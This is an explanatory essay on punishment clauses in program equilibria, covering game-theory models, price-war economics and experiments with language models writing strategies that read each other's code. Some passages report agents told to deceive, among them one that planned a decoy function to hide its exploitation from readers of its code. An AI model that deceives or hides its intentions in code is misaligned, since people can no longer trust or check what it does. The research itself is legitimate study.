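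Giving the simulations an order solves the problem in the harder game. Each program first uses its random numbers to draw a number of earlier steps, which is 0 with probability *e*. If the number is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at every earlier step, giving them random numbers that make them draw smaller numbers. The numbers keep falling, so the simulations always end. Repeating the same simulations could still take an enormous amount of computation, so the programs store each result and reuse it. A program has no information about how many steps come after its own, so it cannot detect whether it is in a simulation.

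The result is a record of imaginary rounds, which player 1 can read from the beginning. Player 1 punishes whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect if anybody has. This order exists only in the simulations, since all three players act at once in the actual game. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, each of the other programs detects this with probability at least (1 − *e*)*q*. Player 2 gains 5*q* and loses at least 6(1 − *e*)*q*, so all three can cooperate in equilibrium if *e* is below 1/6.

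Punishers may also need to agree on whether there has been an offence. In another of the paper's examples, three pirates each get 10 gold pieces if all cooperate. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everybody gets 9. Suppose pirate 1's program defects three times out of four, in such a way that each of the others independently detects this with probability at most 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, they often fail to do so together, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they defect instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs.

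Giving all the programs the same random numbers solves this, because both punishers then see the same simulated rounds. But a pirate could still use a private coin toss to decide whether to defect, and the result may differ between the simulation and the real game. So if a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the others receive a special symbol instead of its action, and in the equilibria that the paper constructs they punish it even if the hidden action was to cooperate.

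## Whether punishment is ever carried out

In the program equilibrium that Tennenholtz constructed, the players all submit the same text, so every comparison succeeds, each program plays its agreed action, and the punishment clauses never run, however severe they are. This holds if each player submits a single program that is exactly the one the others expect, all players know the base game and everyone's payoffs, and every program receives the others' source code without error.

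The agreed action can itself be harmful. In the arrangement where Row always cooperates and Column defects with probability 0.6, Column's defections are part of the agreement, but an observer who saw only the actions could mistake them for punishment.

The punishment clause affects the players even though it doesn't run. Tennenholtz points out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that others can compare with their own. When two CliqueBots meet, neither executes its "defect" line, but each checks that the other contains the same line.

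Economists had noticed something similar in repeated games. Some models explain how firms can keep prices high by threatening to retaliate against any firm that cheats. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, objected that the incentives in these models are "so perfect that the deterrent mechanisms are never observed". Someone with only a record of prices might then be unable to tell whether the firms were colluding or competing. Green and Porter argued that this perfection came from assuming no uncertainty. The same is true of program games, where punishment can occur if any of the three conditions fails.

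### Rival CliqueBots

Suppose two versions of CliqueBot, A and B, differ by one space, and each player submits one of them at random with equal probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who submits A earns 3 if the opponent also submits A and 1 if the opponent submits B, for an average of 2. The same goes for B. Any other program differs from both, so both defect against it and it earns at most 1. The players are therefore in equilibrium, but half of their meetings end in mutual defection, although neither tried to exploit the other.

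A more tolerant program would not help a player who adopted it alone. If it cooperated with both A and B, it would earn 0, because both would defect against it.

More versions lower the average payoff. If each player picks from *n* versions with equal probability, the average payoff is 1 + 2/*n*. With ten versions it is 1.2, and nine out of ten meetings end in punishment. This is still an equilibrium, since no other text earns more than 1.

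In Chicken, both drivers go straight and get 0 when their versions don't match. With two equally likely versions, half the meetings end in a crash and the average payoff is 1.5. A driver who switched to SwerveBot would get only 1, so neither gains by switching. With four versions, the average falls to 0.75, and a driver would do better with SwerveBot. An equilibrium in Chicken can therefore have at most three equally likely versions, while one in the prisoner's dilemma can have any number.

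Players who learned from experience would probably not stay in such an equilibrium. If the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma submits A with probability *p*, A earns 1 + 2*p* and B earns 3 − 2*p*. Once A becomes slightly more common than B, it is the better choice, so players would tend to settle on one text and the punishment would stop. Players who meet only once cannot learn this way.

### When authors guess wrong

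A Nash equilibrium requires each player to be right about what the others will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) drops this requirement. In a *subjective equilibrium*, each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs about the opponent's program, even if those beliefs are false.

Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which two people each have an AI assistant that negotiates the time of a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same slot.

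| | Column picks Slot 1 | Column picks Slot 2 | Column picks Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row likes Slot 1 best and Column likes Slot 2 best. Each can submit a stubborn program, which always picks its author's favourite slot, or a conditional program, which does the same unless the opponent's code is exactly the stubborn program, in which case it picks the opponent's favourite. The conditional program looks sensible because it gets its author's favourite slot against an opponent that yields and avoids a clash with a stubborn one, so each person might expect the other to submit it.

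Suppose Row thinks Column will submit the conditional program with probability *q* and the stubborn one otherwise. Row's stubborn program earns 3 against the conditional program and 0 against the stubborn one, averaging 3*q*. If Row submits any other program, both of Column's possible programs pick Slot 2, so Row earns at most 1. The stubborn program is therefore Row's best choice if *q* is above 1/3. Column can reason the same way, and if both do, they both submit stubborn programs, the assistants pick different slots, and both people get 0.

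Neither stubborn program contains a punishment clause. The conditional program does threaten to miss the meeting rather than yield to an opponent that has not committed itself. Both authors committed themselves in order to escape this threat, and so they caused the missed meeting they were trying to avoid. The assistants could read each other's code, but this made no difference because the stubborn programs ignored it.

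This clash is not a Nash equilibrium, because either person would get 1 instead of 0 by yielding. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that subjective equilibrium is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. Their example shows that careful program authors can end up in such a clash, but not how often they would. They propose programs that renegotiate when this happens, for example by moving to Slot 3.

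### Threats against a target with private information

Punishment can also occur when both players' beliefs are as accurate as their information allows. Suppose a threatener publishes a program that demands something worth 2 to the threatener. If the target's program refuses, the threatener's program punishes the target, which lowers the target's payoff by 3 and the threatener's by 1. Complying lowers the target's payoff by either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and only the target knows which. The table lists the threatener's payoff first.

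| | Target complies | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Complying costs the target 1** | 2, −1 | −1, −3 |
| **Complying costs the target 4** | 2, −4 | −1, −3 |

A target that would lose 1 by complying does so, and one that would lose 4 prefers the punishment, so the threatener has to carry out the threat half the time. It still earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, compared with 0 if it made no threat. If *p* is the probability that the target would lose only 1 by complying, the threatener earns 3*p* − 1 on average. The threat is worth making whenever *p* is above 1/3, even if it fails almost two times out of three.

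The threatener's program can see from the target's code that the target will refuse, but not how much the target would have lost by complying. If the program spared every target that refused, a target that would lose 1 by complying would refuse too. The program has to punish all refusals because it can't distinguish a target that would lose too much by complying from one that is pretending it would.

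A threatener that knew the cost would make the demand only when complying cost 1. It would then earn 2 half the time, for an average of 1, and would never have to punish. Both players could therefore gain if the target could prove its cost. The threatener's program could spare any target that proved a cost of 4, and a target that offered no proof would reveal that its cost was 1, a process economists call *unravelling*.

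### Disclosure with conditions attached

Proving one piece of information can mean revealing another. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

Suppose that country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and that war costs each side 0.1. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which country 2 will accept in either case, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak country 2 will accept. Country 1 then gets 0.8 if country 2 is weak and an expected 0.2 from war if it is strong. If the two are equally likely, the low offer gives country 1 an average of 0.5,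 more than the 0.4 it would keep with the high offer, so it makes the low offer and war occurs half the time.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to verify its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, country 1 doesn't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, country 2 would get an offer of 0.6, which is no better than it expects from war, and country 1 would also attack its weak point. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war.

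DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a commitment device that discloses information only to a suitably committed opponent. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to offering a strong country 2 the full 0.7 and to leaving the weak point alone. The countries then avoid the war.

In the general version, all players submit matching devices, which reveal their owners' information to one another and then play the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and reveal nothing to it, because the punishment may depend on the deviator not having their information. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast this with earlier devices that revealed their owners' information unconditionally and so left the punisher open to exploitation.

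The economist Françoise Forges proved a folk theorem in 2013 for commitment devices that cannot disclose information. Her equilibria have to be *incentive compatible*, which means that no player can gain by acting as though their private information were different. Giving 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one is not incentive compatible, because a weak country would claim to be strong. If devices can verify the claim, this requirement is unnecessary. Players can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player, whatever their private information, at least what that player could expect while being punished.

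Private information alone therefore no longer makes punishment unavoidable. But the theorem covers wasteful outcomes as well as efficient ones, so conditional disclosure allows peace but does not guarantee it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a program that works this way, based on Oesterheld's simulating version of FairBot. Copies of it always carry out the agreement when they meet. To make sure it stops running, the program cuts short some of its simulations, so it occasionally punishes a different program that would have cooperated. Open source code has a similar weak point, because an AI system that can prove something about itself only by sharing its source code or all of its neural network's parameters may reveal weaknesses that others can exploit.

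### Misread code and price wars

Suppose that players read each other's code imperfectly. Each CliqueBot has a 10% chance of misreading its opponent, so that it takes a copy for a different program or a different program for a copy. When two copies meet in the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate 81% of the time. In the other 19% of meetings, at least one of them defects by mistake. The average payoff is

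0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

A DefectBot facing CliqueBot earns 5 when CliqueBot mistakes it for a copy and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. CliqueBot remains the better choice until the error rate reaches about 37%. Misreading therefore causes frequent punishment even at error rates well below the level that would remove the deterrent.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* represents partial information about an opponent as a probability for each program it might be. A version of FairBot cooperates if the programs that provably cooperate with it have a high enough total probability. It can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of them. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, study repeated games in which players have a chance of understanding their opponent's intentions. They prove a result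 similar to the folk theorem even when this source of information is weak.

In Green and Porter's model, firms agree to restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. If the price falls below an agreed *trigger price*, they all return for a fixed period to the larger quantities they would produce without an agreement, and then restrict output again. A firm that secretly produces more than its share earns more immediately but makes such a period more likely.

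In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still happen whenever demand is low enough. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so they all know that low demand caused the low price. They fight the price war anyway, because producing the larger quantity is each firm's best response when the others do so. If they made an exception whenever they knew that nobody had cheated, they would never fight, and each firm would then have a reason to cheat.

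Green and Porter illustrate this with an industry in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms have about one price war a year, so they spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Green and Porter admit that their assumptions rarely hold exactly, but they think this industry fits them well. In their model price wars sustain the cartel, although economists had usually interpreted them as a sign that it was breaking down.

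Porter found that, because price wars reduce profits, firms do best to accept somewhat lower profits in normal times so that the wars can be rarer and shorter. Players in Tennenholtz's equilibrium have no such reason to limit punishment, because it is never carried out.

### Threats that players test

Spiegler (2005), in *Testing threats in repeated games*, considers players who want evidence of a threat before they give in to it. He imagines that each player has to justify their behaviour to an outside audience, as a leader does to voters. A player who gives up an immediate gain for fear of punishment must be able to point to an occasion when the opponent punished somebody for taking it.

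In Spiegler's *Nash equilibrium with tests*, a player who first meets a threat of punishment takes the immediate gain anyway and sees what happens, then later gives in to the threat. His example is a repeated game of Chicken between patient drivers. Each gets 4 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

| Round | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Payoffs |
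|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | swerves | goes straight | 1, 5 |
| **2** | goes straight | swerves | 5, 1 |
| **3** | swerves | goes straight | 1, 5 |
| **4 onwards** | swerves | swerves | 4, 4 |

Driver 2 goes straight in the first round to test driver 1's threat, and driver 1 retaliates by going straight in the second. This also tests driver 2, who retaliates in the third round. Driver 1 does not respond, and both swerve from then on. Spiegler shows that lasting cooperation in this game requires at least one driver to pass up a chance to reciprocate.

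The tests lower both drivers' payoffs. Driver 2 gets 11 over the first three rounds and could have had 12 by swerving each time. Driver 1 gets 6 over the second and third rounds and could have had 8. The players knowingly accept these losses, so their behaviour is a Nash equilibrium only after the tests end.

In a game played once, a player can't defect to test whether the opponent will punish it in a later round. If the opponent's source code is published, the player can instead run it with DefectBot's code as its input and see whether it defects, without losing anything. This is good evidence only if the published program is the one that will play, and if it cannot detect that it is in a trial run.

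### Whether an unused clause survives

An idle clause is also weak because its owner may have no reason to keep it. If everybody else submits FairBot, a player earns 3 by submitting either FairBot or CooperateBot, which is FairBot without the punishment clause. A player could therefore drop the clause without losing anything, and so could the next player.

Dropping the punishment clause may even raise a program's payoff if payoffs shrink with computing time, as they do in the program games studied in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*. FairBot has to search for a proof, while CooperateBot cooperates immediately, so CooperateBot would get a slightly higher payoff in such games.

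Consider a large population whose members meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. A fraction *c* of them use CooperateBot, a fraction *f* use FairBot and a fraction *d* use DefectBot. Their average payoffs, ignoring computing time, are

- CooperateBot: 3(*c* + *f*)
- FairBot: 3(*c* + *f*) + *d*
- DefectBot: 5*c* + *f* + *d*.

FairBot earns exactly *d* more than CooperateBot, so the clause helps only when DefectBots are present. Without them, only chance can change the proportions of CooperateBots and FairBots. Once CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, a new DefectBot earns more than either, and DefectBots become more common.

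If successful programs spread, DefectBots do not take over permanently as long as some FairBots remain. While DefectBots are around, FairBots do better than CooperateBots and eventually outnumber them. FairBots then also earn more than DefectBots, which begin to die out. But if every FairBot has disappeared before the first DefectBot arrives, no program punishes DefectBots and they take over. Occasional defectors thus help preserve FairBot's punishment clause by giving FairBots an advantage over CooperateBots.

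*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies this kind of competition among eight programs, including DUPOC, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. In most simulated populations, DUPOC survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and all three cooperate with one another. No program in the set earns more against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC does.

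A few punishers are enough to keep exploiters out. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of these eight programs, each player submits DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. With these payoffs, if one player submits CooperateBot with a probability above 2/3, the other does better by submitting DefectBot. Another program in the set exploits TitForTatBot, which limits how far TitForTatBot can replace DUPOC.

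PrudentBot protects the clause better because it defects against CooperateBot. But FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, so players can switch from PrudentBot to FairBot without lowering their payoff. If everyone eventually switched, players could also drop the clause altogether without lowering their payoff. While any PrudentBots remain, CooperateBots do worse than both FairBots and PrudentBots.

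CliqueBot's clause can't drift away like this, because its equilibrium is strict and a player who deletes the clause gets a lower payoff. A player who makes a harmless change also gets a lower payoff. If half the players corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, the two halves would defect against each other.

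## What happens when programs and language models play with open code

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong wrote 21 programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Several entrants guessed wrong about what the others would submit. Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, announced that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and acted at random.

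Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to answer. The winner, submitted by Margaret Sy, defected with 80% probability and scored 39 points in 20 games. On average it would cooperate in four games out of 20, but it cooperated in only one. The chance of one or none is about 7%. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entry | What it did | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
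|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | cooperated only with the three CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| **selbram** | tried to copy its opponent, but defected in every tournament game | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Margaret Sy** | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| **HonoreDB** | defected against programs that cooperated with DefectBot, and copied the rest | 23 | 26.43 |
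| **Three CooperateBots** | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26.1 |

At least seven of the 21 entries, the three CooperateBots and four random programs, had no punishment clause. Other entries had clauses that failed to detect a defector. The program that finished last, with 20 points, searched its opponent's code for particular words. It cooperated with selbram's program because that code contained the word "quine" (a program that prints its own text), and it would have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, whose code contained none of the words.

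Some clauses ran far more often than their programmers expected. selbram's program had an extra check meant to make it defect against CooperateBots, random programs and others that did not meaningfully simulate it. selbram expected to meet many programs that copied their opponents and to cooperate with them, but the program defected against all 20. It still did well, because most of the programs that cooperated with it would have cooperated with any defector.

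HonoreDB's program worked much like PrudentBot. It simulated its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise copied the opponent's move. It scored lower than all but one entry, partly because of Quinn's program, which waited nine seconds before defecting so that any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. That opponent then got 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn got 1 either way and saw no reason not to lower a rival's score. The delay could not have deterred anyone, since entrants did not see each other's code before submitting.

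Authors did respond to punishment they only imagined. The entrant nshepperd had planned to defect against programs that cooperated with DefectBot, which would have exploited CooperateBots. nshepperd removed this condition, expecting that programs that judge an opponent by how it treats others would defect in response. The three CooperateBots then went unexploited. nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran simulations itself. One person who submitted a CooperateBot had first run a trial tournament with strategies from the forum's discussion. CooperateBot did fairly well because many of those strategies rewarded programs for cooperating with it. In both cases, the threat that influenced the author came from a discussion, not from a program the author had read.

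### Language models as programmers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs, but first tested how well models could read such programs. They asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public code library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name replaced by a meaningless string. Mistral Small, a much weaker model, was right 40% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step first.

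This test measures whether a model can detect unprovoked defection, but not whether it can detect a punishment clause. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and CooperateBot all cooperate with CooperateBot in every round, so a model could classify all three correctly without detecting that the first two retaliate.

In the main experiment, two agents running the model Kimi-K2 played each other over ten *meta-rounds*. In each meta-round, each agent wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. From the second meta-round on, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play before writing its next program. Each program also received the opponent's current code while it ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing of agents.

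They also used the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

The agents differed only in their instructions:

- *Payoff maximisers* had to maximise their score and defend against attempts to reduce it.
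- *Cooperative* agents also had to maximise their score, but by cooperating wherever possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent. They could defend their score against exploitation if necessary.
- *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent whenever this helped them, including through the appearance of their code.

Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and checked whether it was a countermeasure, an attempt at exploitation, an imitation, a feint, or unrelated to the opponent's program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures, deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and payoff maximisers did some of both. Only deceptive agents used feints with any frequency. From the second meta-round on, GPT-4o judged 9.9% of the programs to be unrelated to the opponent's.

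None of these features is the same as a punishment clause. A countermeasure can be a threat to defect, but in the Coin Game it can also be a better route to a coin. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often programs contained a punishment clause or how often one ran. Both cooperative agents and payoff maximisers also had instructions to defend their scores, which makes the countermeasures harder to interpret.

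All three types of agent generally earned most against cooperative agents. Deceptive agents and payoff maximisers exploited the cooperative ones to a degree that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call moderate. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

### Reading code when there is a next round

The experiment allows three kinds of punishment. A program can respond to the opponent's current code, as CliqueBot does, or to the opponent's earlier moves, as tit-for-tat does. The agents can also retaliate by changing their programs between meta-rounds.

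Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round, when the agents had no history to go on, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, as the agents replaced code that analysed the opponent with variants of tit-for-tat. The programs therefore came to defect in response to the opponent's past moves, which doesn't require access to its source code.

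One possible reason is that the language model could read the opponent's program only between meta-rounds. During play, the Python program had to rely on much cruder tools, such as text searches. The model also saw the opponent's program from the previous meta-round, not the current one that the Python program read. The opponent could have replaced its program in between, so a threat the model saw might have been gone.

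The prisoner's dilemma agents knew how many rounds and meta-rounds there would be. Against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, while another tit-for-tat program would earn 30. The opponent's agent can usually respond in the next meta-round, but in the last meta-round only a program that read the planned defection in its opponent's code could have punished it. The agents had largely stopped writing such programs by then. Average payoffs do not show whether cooperation broke down at the end.

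In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent used its plan for the ninth meta-round to explain why it thought its opponent, a payoff maximiser, was safe to exploit. It noted that the opponent always followed the same rule for choosing a coin, ignored past moves and did not react to the other program's decision logic. The agent concluded that it could predict the opponent's next step, and wrote a program that did so before choosing its own. The plan also called for a decoy function to hide this from readers of the code, but the finished program did not contain one. The agent had checked the opponent's code for a reaction before it attacked, but this does not show that a punishment clause would have deterred it. That would require testing the same agent against an opponent with such a clause.

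### Cooperation between similar programs

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3-0324 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of CliqueBot. Two agents independently wrote programs, which then played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Over ten repetitions, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

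By a rough count from these figures, 58 of the 400 moves (two programs playing 20 rounds in each of ten games) were defections. Only one came straight after mutual cooperation. The other 57 came in the first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but so would two programs that judged each other too different to cooperate from the start.

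The prompt also included some dubious triggers. It suggested counting how often the opponent's code contained "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE", and being cautious about long and complex programs. A program that counted these words could treat a punishment clause as a sign of hostility, since the clause has to mention defection. The prompt recommended tit-for-tat as a fallback and suggested cooperating at first, so some of the cooperation may have had nothing to do with similarity.

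### Repetition and public commitments

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of helping language models cooperate. It tested six models, including some from Google's Gemini 3 family, on the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma (in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price), a trust game and a three-player public goods game. In the ordinary one-shot versions, all six models defected throughout, whether or not they used extended reasoning.

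The four mechanisms were:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with a fixed probability and remember what happened.
- *Reputation.* Players meet new partners and can see how those partners behaved before.
- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator choose for them. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do, depending on who delegates.
- *Contracts.* Players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

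None of these involves reading an opponent's source code. Mediation is the closest, because the mediator's plan is public and can include a punishment. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player then gets 2 if both delegate, but a player who refuses while the other delegates faces a defection and gets at most 1. The mediator responds to the refusal to delegate, so it does not need to predict the other player's move.

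A contract can also deter defection by making each defector pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector then gets 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1, so either would do better to cooperate and collect 1.5. Unlike punishment by defection, this penalty compensates the victim.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain, in subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. In their experiments, however, contracts and mediation worked best, and cooperation under repetition fell sharply when the models faced varying partners. Cooperation under the mechanisms increased when more successful models became more common in a simulated population.

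Mediation may work better than repetition because a mediator gives all players the same plan, whereas repetition leaves each model to work out for itself when to retaliate and when to forgive. Earlier models may also have retaliated too little. Tewolde and colleagues cite Fontana and others, who found earlier language models more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The better results with mediation suggest that models respond to a commitment they can read in advance, but not that they could work out the same commitment from an opponent's code.

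### Selection among programs as transparency rises

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses simulations that show exactly what triggers a punishment clause. The players are eight short programs, not language models. DUPOC, the length-limited FairBot, defects against five of the eight. Two of these, DefectBot and a program called OBot, defect against it too. The other three, including CUPOD, cooperate with DUPOC, but it punishes them because they are too hard to verify. For two of the three, this result depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem about proof length.

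When programs could read each other's full code, every simulated population that started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. The clause does not run in the final populations, but before then it reduces the payoffs of programs that defect against DUPOC. Adding two programs lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%, and reversing the assumption about proof lengths with the original eight lowered it to 95.9%.

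The game also has an equilibrium in which players regularly defect. Half the players use CooperateBot, a third use OBot and a sixth use a program called EBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everything else, including copies of itself. On average, both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 meetings. None of the simulated populations settled at this equilibrium under full transparency.

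The simulations then gave each program only a signal about its opponent, which assigned a probability to every program that the opponent might be. A program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with, if it could identify them, had a total probability that reached a threshold called its *caution*. *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (the signal reveals nothing) to 1 (it identifies the opponent). One kind of signal reflected how similarly programs behaved, and another how similar their code was.

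| Required probability | Transparency at which full cooperation appears, behaviour signal | The same, code signal |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

With the behaviour signal and a required probability of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below this threshold, populations usually ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges of low transparency they kept cycling.

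Blurred signals can undermine cooperation in two ways. A defector may look so much like a cooperator that its opponent does not punish it, or two cooperators may be so unsure about each other that both punish. More cautious programs are less prone to the first problem but more prone to the second, which fits the finding that they need more transparency before they cooperate. Under the opposite assumption about proof lengths, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

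### Deterrence and its rivals

A punishment clause deters a person or model only if they would have chosen differently without it. The simulations cannot show deterrence, because none of their programs anticipates anything. Programs with higher payoffs become more common, so punishment works only by making defectors rarer.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection, using the average payoffs of their three types of agent. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. They suggest that cooperative agents did better there because tit-for-tat is cooperative and easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. They also note that tit-for-tat is common in models' training text. A model might therefore write it because it is familiar,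 without weighing the opponent's threat.

CoopEval has a useful comparison that the open-code experiments lack, because it also tested the same models with no mechanism available, and they defected. Most of the models' stated reasons also referred to self-interest. But a mediator adds both a punishment and an obvious plan for the players to agree on, and the plan alone might help them cooperate.

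A cleaner experiment would use one round and no history. The researchers would show a model two versions of its opponent's program, identical except that one defects against programs that defect and the other cooperates with everyone. If the model exploited only the second version, the threat to punish would have deterred it. Repeating this in Chicken would show whether models also believe a threat that would hurt the program carrying it out. Punishing doesn't lower the punisher's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the Coin Game a player who retaliates by taking the opponent's coin earns a point.

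The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Kimi-K2 wrote the programs in the main open-code experiment, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote the similarity-based ones. Both models date from 2025. Newer models may be better at reading an opponent's threats, but also at writing code that hides what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results do not show which would matter more.

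## How severe a threat can be when it is not expected to run

The experiments on open code used mild penalties, since the worst a program could do to its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma was defect. An author who expects the punishment clause never to run has no obvious reason to keep the punishment mild. The author's expected loss from a threat is the probability of having to carry it out times the loss from doing so. If both authors submit the same text and the programs read each other perfectly, that probability is zero, so on this argument the expected loss is zero however harsh the threat.

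Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a third action, X, and both players get −100 if either uses it. A CliqueBot that plays X when the programs' texts differ still cooperates with its own copy, so two authors who submit it get 3 each. An author who switches to DefectBot gets −100. Against the ordinary CliqueBot, which defects when the texts differ, the same switch gives 1, which is already worse than 3. So if the programs read each other perfectly, threatening X doesn't lower the authors' payoffs, but it deters switching no better than threatening to defect.

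### Severity in repeated play

In a repeated game, a punishment can only be so severe, because somebody has to carry it out. Suppose the punishment described earlier for repeated Chicken lasts *k* rounds instead of one. From its start, each driver gets nothing for *k* rounds and then 3 per round, for a total of 3*d*ᵏ / (1 − *d*). A driver who swerves in the first of these rounds gets 1 at once and then faces the whole punishment again, so crashing is at least as good only if 3*d*ᵏ ≥ 1. When *d* is 0.9, the drivers can credibly threaten ten crashes but not eleven, because a driver facing eleven would do better to swerve in every round and get 1 each time.

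According to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), the economist Dilip Abreu argued that collusion between firms is limited by how severely they can credibly threaten to punish a firm that cheats. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proves that when players discount the future, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. Abreu calls the threats to switch to these equilibria, one for each player, an *optimal penal code*. These threats alone can support any subgame-perfect pattern of play, so a game with *n* players needs only *n* + 1 paths of play, the agreed one and a punishment for each player.

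Small and large offences bring the same punishment, so there is no need, in Abreu's words, to "make the punishment fit the crime". If a player departs from their own punishment, it starts again from the beginning.

A program removes Abreu's limit, since nobody decides anything after the trigger fires. The author of a punishment clause can therefore write in any harm that the base game allows. (X would escape the limit even in repeated play. If both players are due to use X for ever, neither gains anything by stopping alone.)

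### Rare and heavy penalties

A more severe penalty is useful when a program can miss a deviation. Suppose the program detects a defector with probability *q* and otherwise cooperates. If the penalty is defection, the defector averages 5 − 4*q*, which is no better than the 3 it would get by cooperating when *q* is at least 1/2. If the penalty is X, the defector averages 5 − 105*q*, and *q* needs to be only 2/105, or about 1.9%.

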